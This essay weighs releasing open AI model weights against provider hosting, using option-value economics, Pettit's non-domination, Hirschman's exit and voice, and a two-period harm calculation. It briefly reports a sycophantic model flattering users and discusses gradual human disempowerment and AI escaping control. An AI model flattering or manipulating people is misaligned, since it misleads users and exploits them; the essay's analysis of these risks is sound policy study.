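Better records of misuse would help most. When police, hotlines or security companies investigate a case, they could record which model the offender used, whether it was open or hosted, and whether the offender had tried the other kind first. Some AI-generated images contain traces of the software that made them, though offenders can remove them. If offenders mostly used hosted models even when equally good open ones were available, critics would have to lower their estimate of how much harm release adds.

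For biology, researchers could run controlled trials on harmless laboratory tasks. One group of novices would use search engines and hosted models with their normal safeguards, and another would also have an open model without safeguards. If the second group did much better in the laboratory, that would support holding such models back. If there were no difference, the result would be reassuring only about the models tested, so researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improved.

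Independent teams should also test data filtering on much larger models, against attackers with more time and money than those in the 2025 experiment. If the filtering still worked, a developer could publish a useful model without the most dangerous knowledge, and being unable to repair it later would matter less.

Finally, researchers could measure how well defenders use the lag. For serious flaws that closed models discover, they would record what share of affected systems still had the flaws when an open model could find them. If the share were small, the lag of four to seven months would be a real protection against cyberattacks, but attackers would lose little by waiting if most systems were still vulnerable.

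## Whose agency does irreversible release protect?

Better measurements could show how much harm release does, but people would still disagree about who should have the power to prevent it. Supporters and opponents of release can both claim to defend human agency, because the term has two senses. Individual agency is a person's power to direct their own affairs, for instance to keep using a model they know. Collective agency is a society's power to correct its mistakes, including by withdrawing a technology that has turned out badly.

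Irreversible release can give people who hold a copy of a model more control over it while making it harder for the public to restrict its use. Suppose someone downloads a model, and two years later researchers find that it gives teenagers dangerous advice. The person who downloaded it can keep using it whatever anyone else decides. A foreign company that has built the model into a homework app may also be able to keep using it, even if the parliament of the country where the teenagers live has voted to stop it.

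### Living at a provider's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers the most demanding account of what individuals lose when they depend on a provider. He argues that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave still acts only by the master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow. In an interview with Prospect, Pettit said that you can't be free "under the thumb of another person", even a very nice one. He calls the freedom the slave lacks non-domination, after the Roman word for a master's rule.

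The two views differ on when GPT-4o's users lost some of their freedom. If freedom means the absence of interference, they lost it on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI removed the model. On Pettit's view, if it applies to them at all, they had lacked it since the launch in May 2024 and still lacked it after OpenAI restored the model, because OpenAI could remove the model at any time. People subject to someone else's discretion may also change their behavior to avoid provoking that person. After the routing change of September 2025, for example, a GPT-4o user might have avoided mentioning a death in the family to keep the system from switching models.

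The comparison with slavery is extreme, since a subscriber can cancel, but domination comes in degrees. It is worse when the power covers important choices and is hard to escape. A shopkeeper who stops selling someone's favorite biscuits hardly dominates them, but a company has more serious power over a disabled person who uses its model to get through the day.

Providers' power over users would grow if people could no longer manage without AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes open weights as the only way an AI can be the user's property. The post suggests that if AI becomes central to the future, open weights could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". It also concedes that releasing weights removes gatekeeping and lets criminals use the models.

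Yeomen owned their land, but Pettit's main remedy for domination is law, rather than property that others can't reach. He wants laws that stop the powerful from interfering at will, and citizens who can contest those laws. Such laws interfere with people without dominating them, because nobody imposes them at will. A statute requiring a year's notice before a model is retired would therefore reduce OpenAI's domination of its users. OpenAI's own retirement policy does much less, because the company can rewrite it. So non-domination supports binding providers at least as directly as it supports releasing weights, provided that someone other than the provider does the binding.

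Release can also create domination. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to break into strangers' computers has a power over them that they never accepted and cannot contest. If unused power counts, those strangers are less free as soon as the criminal has the model. Critics of Pettit extend this reasoning and argue that it makes freedom impossible, since enough of a person's fellow citizens could always band together to interfere. Anyone using Pettit's idea has to say which unused powers matter, and a reasonable answer is those that someone could easily exercise and get away with. Providers plainly have such a power over their models, but whether criminals gain one from a particular release depends on what the model can do and how well people have defended themselves.

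### Leaving and complaining

Dependence matters less to people who can leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman identified two basic responses to an organization whose performance is getting worse. As Wu summarizes, people can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"), and their loyalty affects which they choose.

A ChatGPT subscriber who disliked GPT-5 could switch to Google or Anthropic, but would have had to leave GPT-4o behind. Wu points out that other models aren't necessarily a real alternative if people can't transfer the ways of working they've developed. Wu also cites research arguing that customers who can't take their data elsewhere have less bargaining power when a service changes. Lai describes a study in which some users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Published weights would have let both groups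 of users take the model itself with them.

The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because a company has more reason to listen to customers who might leave. If another host had offered GPT-4o in February 2026, campaigners could have threatened to take their subscriptions there. The threat might not have worked, since OpenAI had already decided that it could do without them, but they could still have used the model through the other host.

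Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The Nigerian railways he studied continued to perform badly despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, while public money protected them from the lost revenue. An AI company could similarly lose its most attentive users, because people who know enough to run their own copy of a model are also likely to notice subtle faults. The remaining users would no longer benefit from those people's complaints.

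Voice works only if somebody can act on a complaint. When Senator Blackburn complained about Gemma, Google could remove it from AI Studio but not from other people's computers. Someone who has never used a model can't protect themselves by leaving it. If a stranger's copy harms them, all they can do is complain, and after release the developer can no longer do what they ask.

### The value of waiting

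Critics of release can draw on an idea from environmental economics about irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain future with its average, and Henry showed that this leads them to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

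A forest with invented values shows why. Suppose that from next year on, farmland on the site would be worth 100. The forest will turn out to be worth either 160, if scientists find a useful drug in its plants, or 20 if they don't, and the chances are equal. Its average value is 90, so a planner who has to decide today will clear it. A planner who can wait a year will keep the forest if it proves to be worth 160 and clear it if it proves to be worth 20. This gives an average of (160 + 100)/2 = 130. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general formula:

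option value = average of the better outcome − better of the two averages

Here it is 130 − 100 = 30. The planner should wait unless a year without the farm costs more than that. The result is never negative, and it is zero if the planner learns nothing or would make the same choice regardless.

Publishing weights resembles clearing a forest, since a developer can publish next year but can't unpublish. The comparison is imperfect, because Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. A provider learns about a hosted model by watching how people use it, but outside researchers learn some things only by examining the weights. Waiting makes less sense to the extent that this knowledge depends on release.

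Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to assessing public projects, gives climate policy as an example. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the damage from warming while governments wait may also be irreversible. Similarly, a researcher who needed GPT-4o for a study this year can't recover the lost time. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, adds that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay often reduces the benefits of acting. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights in 2031, many people who wanted them would have moved on.

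Option value may not be the largest factor in the decision. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forests benefit other countries. For AI models too, estimating the harm of a fault correctly may matter more than option value.

The planner in these models decides on behalf of everyone, whereas a company that hosts an AI model decides on its own behalf whether to publish it later. Society keeps its options open only if someone who answers to the public can use them, such as a regulator that can order a recall or require publication.

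### Ulysses and his crew

A developer might publish weights because it doesn't trust its own later decisions. The political theorist Jon Elster studied this kind of self-binding and used Ulysses as his model. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, but he expected to choose badly once he heard it. So he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him however much he begged.

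New managers at an AI company may want to save money by retiring an old model, or a government may order the company to switch it off. Publishing the weights in advance binds the company more firmly than any promise, because it can't withdraw existing copies, even under pressure.

A release of weights can't be undone, whereas Ulysses' crew untied him from the mast once the ship had passed the Sirens' island. Ulysses also bound only himself, while a developer that publishes weights takes the power of recall away from future governments and from people whom a fault might harm, without their consent. Jon Elster came to doubt that even constitutions are acts of self-binding, because the people who write them mostly bind others, but most constitutions can be amended.

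OpenAI didn't ask GPT-4o's users for consent either when it retired the model. No policy on releasing or withdrawing models will have everyone's consent, so lack of consent can't be a decisive objection to release. The stronger objection is that no one can reverse a mistaken release for the people it harms. Users harmed by a mistaken retirement can still persuade the provider to restore the model, as GPT-4o's users did in August 2025, though they failed six months later.

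### A calculation with two periods

A small mathematical model can compare the risk of a fault with the risk of an unwanted withdrawal. An AI model gives its users a benefit b over the best substitute in each of two periods. After the first period, a serious fault appears with probability p. Independently, the provider withdraws the model for its own reasons with probability q.

If the developer publishes the weights at the start, users have the benefit in both periods. If a fault appears, nobody can recall the copies, and they do harm H. On average, release is worth:

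2b − pH

If the provider hosts the model instead, users have the benefit in the first period. They have it in the second only if no fault appears and the provider doesn't withdraw the model anyway. The provider recalls a faulty model before it does harm, so hosting is worth:

b + (1 − p)(1 − q)b

Release and hosting are worth the same when:

H = b(p + q − pq)/p

Release is better if the harm is smaller than this, and hosting is better if it is larger. The table gives the break-even harm for b = 10.

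| Chance of a fault (p) | Chance of an unwanted withdrawal (q) | Break-even harm (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 307 |

When q is 0, the provider withdraws the model only if it is faulty. Users then lose a benefit of 10 and recall prevents harm of H, so the break-even harm is 10. A less trustworthy provider makes release more attractive, and at q = 0.3 release is better unless the fault does harm of more than 37. A law or contract that reduced q from 0.3 to 0.05 would lower the break-even harm to 14.5. For any harm between 14.5 and 37, binding the provider in this way would make hosting better than release.

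Under current practice, q may be well above 0.3. Providers now retire some models after about a year, so if each period lasts a year, withdrawal is often close to certain. But many users like the replacement just as much, so b is close to zero for them.

The developer could also host the model for one period and publish it only if no fault appeared. If someone could hold the developer to that plan, users would have the benefit in the second period whenever the model was sound, and the plan would be worth b + (1 − p)b, or 19 when p is 0.1. With q = 0.3 and H = 30, immediate release is worth 17 and permanent hosting 16.3. Waiting is therefore worth 2 more than the better of these, and this difference is the option value as the OECD defines it. This value depends on every serious fault appearing in the first period, but faults can take much longer to appear.

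The calculation also assumes that the provider notices a fault at once and acts on it. If it missed half of all faults, hosted models would do harm too, and the break-even harm at q = 0.3 would rise from 37 to about 52. The formula counts the provider's power only when the provider uses it. Pettit would object to this, and subtracting something from the value of hosting could meet the objection. If the provider's power over users, even unused, reduced that value by 1, the break-even harm at q = 0 would double to 20.

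The most serious omission is that the calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. Suppose that q is 0.3 and that a fault does harm of 35, of which users suffer 5 and strangers 30. Release then beats hosting by 0.2 on average, because users gain 3.2 while strangers lose 3 and receive nothing. If users alone decided, they would choose release however much strangers stood to lose. The total can't show whether it is fair to impose this risk on strangers for users' benefit.

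### A model that flatters its owner

The benefit b is also hard to measure when the model has influenced what its user wants. Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic version of April 2025. If someone had kept a copy and, after a year of hearing that all their ideas were brilliant, refused to give it up, that would be their choice, but the model would have helped to form it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI systems can readily supply the affection, patience and understanding that people struggle to get from each other. They expect society to need time to learn how to live with such companions, as it did with spam and social media addiction. According to Wu, OpenAI presented lower "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

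OpenAI is poorly placed to judge its users' attachments, though, because it profits from their attention. Wu quotes a post in which a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it "dies soon". One campaigner in Lai's study compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate. Adults are usually allowed to keep habits and relationships that others consider bad for them.

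If people still wanted the model after a few months without it, and after learning how its training made it agreeable, their wish would be harder to dismiss as the model's effect on them. This test is imperfect because people can go on missing something that was bad for them.

A fixed copy also doesn't get any better at pleasing its owner, an advantage that critics of attachment tend to overlook. A provider can train each new version on the reactions of hundreds of millions of people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently than today's recommendation algorithms. Someone with a downloaded model is safe from that unless they fine-tune it themselves. But some users may want a provider to be able to intervene, much as a person trying to quit gambling asks a casino to bar them. They could choose a hosted model, but a ban has little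 force if they can download an unrestricted copy.

### Institutions with their own copies

Large models are expensive to run, so releasing their weights gives full independence mainly to companies and governments. Most individuals still depend on someone else to host the model.

Open weights can free a government from foreign suppliers while its citizens still depend on the government. Advocates sometimes treat the country's independence as if it were the people's. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, a July 2026 Hindustan Times editorial, welcomes open models for freeing countries from foreign suppliers and says that the real question is "who gets to write the rules". If a ministry in Delhi used a hosted model to monitor its critics, the provider could close its account. With a downloaded model, the ministry would no longer depend on a US company or the US government, and its critics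 would have to rely on Indian courts and voters.

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can refuse the provider's changes, but its patients can't choose which version assesses them and may not know that a model is involved. If the hospital keeps a flawed version, release has protected the hospital's agency but left its patients less protected than a recall would have.

### Copies that replace people

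Kulveit and colleagues describe how institutions could escape human control without any AI system rebelling. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people. Companies, for example, need people as workers and customers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, fewer people will earn wages, and companies will have less reason to produce what people without wages want.

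Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The researchers compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies to oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Human soldiers and police can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and governments know this. Automated forces would remove that restraint.

These changes can reinforce each other. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, but it would no longer need them for revenue, so it could more easily ignore them just when they needed it most. Competition drives the process, since companies and states that insist on using people may lose to those that don't. In a mild outcome, people would be comfortable but have little influence. In a severe one, they might be unable to afford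 land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose no measures on open weights, but their argument bears on release in two opposing ways. A freelancer can use a downloaded model to compete with large firms, and an employer can just as easily use one to replace its staff. Rules requiring human oversight of important decisions, or taxes on what AI earns, would be harder to enforce against thousands of private copies than against a few providers. If the process went badly, a society could not slow it by recalling models it had already released.

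But closed models can replace people just as well. If a few companies supplied most of a country's labor, they would have enormous influence over its government, and a government that controlled those companies would have even more. The researchers also propose developing AI delegates to represent people's interests in dealings too fast or complex for them to follow. People might not trust a delegate that a company could alter, so open weights could be a better basis for one.

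It is therefore unclear whether release would speed up or slow disempowerment. This depends on how many institutions would have automated anyway with hosted models, which is again the question of marginal risk. The scenario could also be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment or political conflict might interrupt that progress long before people lost all influence.

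If the scenario is broadly right, the ability to change course is worth more than a list of known faults would suggest. Kulveit and colleagues expect harms that people may not recognize in advance, and they stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a forum post about a different danger, AI systems escaping human control, also stresses the need for time. Its author supports open-source software in general, does not want to regulate open-source AI today, and asks people to look for alternatives to regulation before the risks become extreme.

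### Which findings would matter

Some of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish by following several open-weight models for a few years and recording who runs them, for what purpose, and who can tell the operators to stop. The claim that release protects personal agency would be supported if most use came from individuals, or from hosts that compete for individual customers, and much weaker if it came mainly from institutions that use the models on people who have no say.

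Researchers should examine providers' power to recall models just as closely. For each serious fault in a hosted model, they could record how long the provider took to act, whether it acted to benefit the public or itself, and whether anyone outside the company could force it to act. Critics of release are defending a power that only providers now hold. If providers mostly used that power to retire unprofitable models and were slow to correct dangerous ones, society would lose little collective agency by giving it up.

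Economists could test the fear of replacement by comparing similar firms before and after a capable open model became available in their field. They would check whether the firms cut more jobs than they would have with hosted models alone, and whether more people started their own businesses. Such a study would detect early effects on work, but it could provide little evidence about a loss of political influence over decades.

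No study can determine how much a provider's unused power matters, or how much risk strangers should bear so that someone else can keep a model. Someone who thinks dependence on a provider is wrong in itself may favor release even if providers behave well, while someone who thinks nobody may expose others to serious danger without their consent may oppose it even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Both could still accept the release of GPT-4o's text weights if the evidence showed little danger to anyone but its users.
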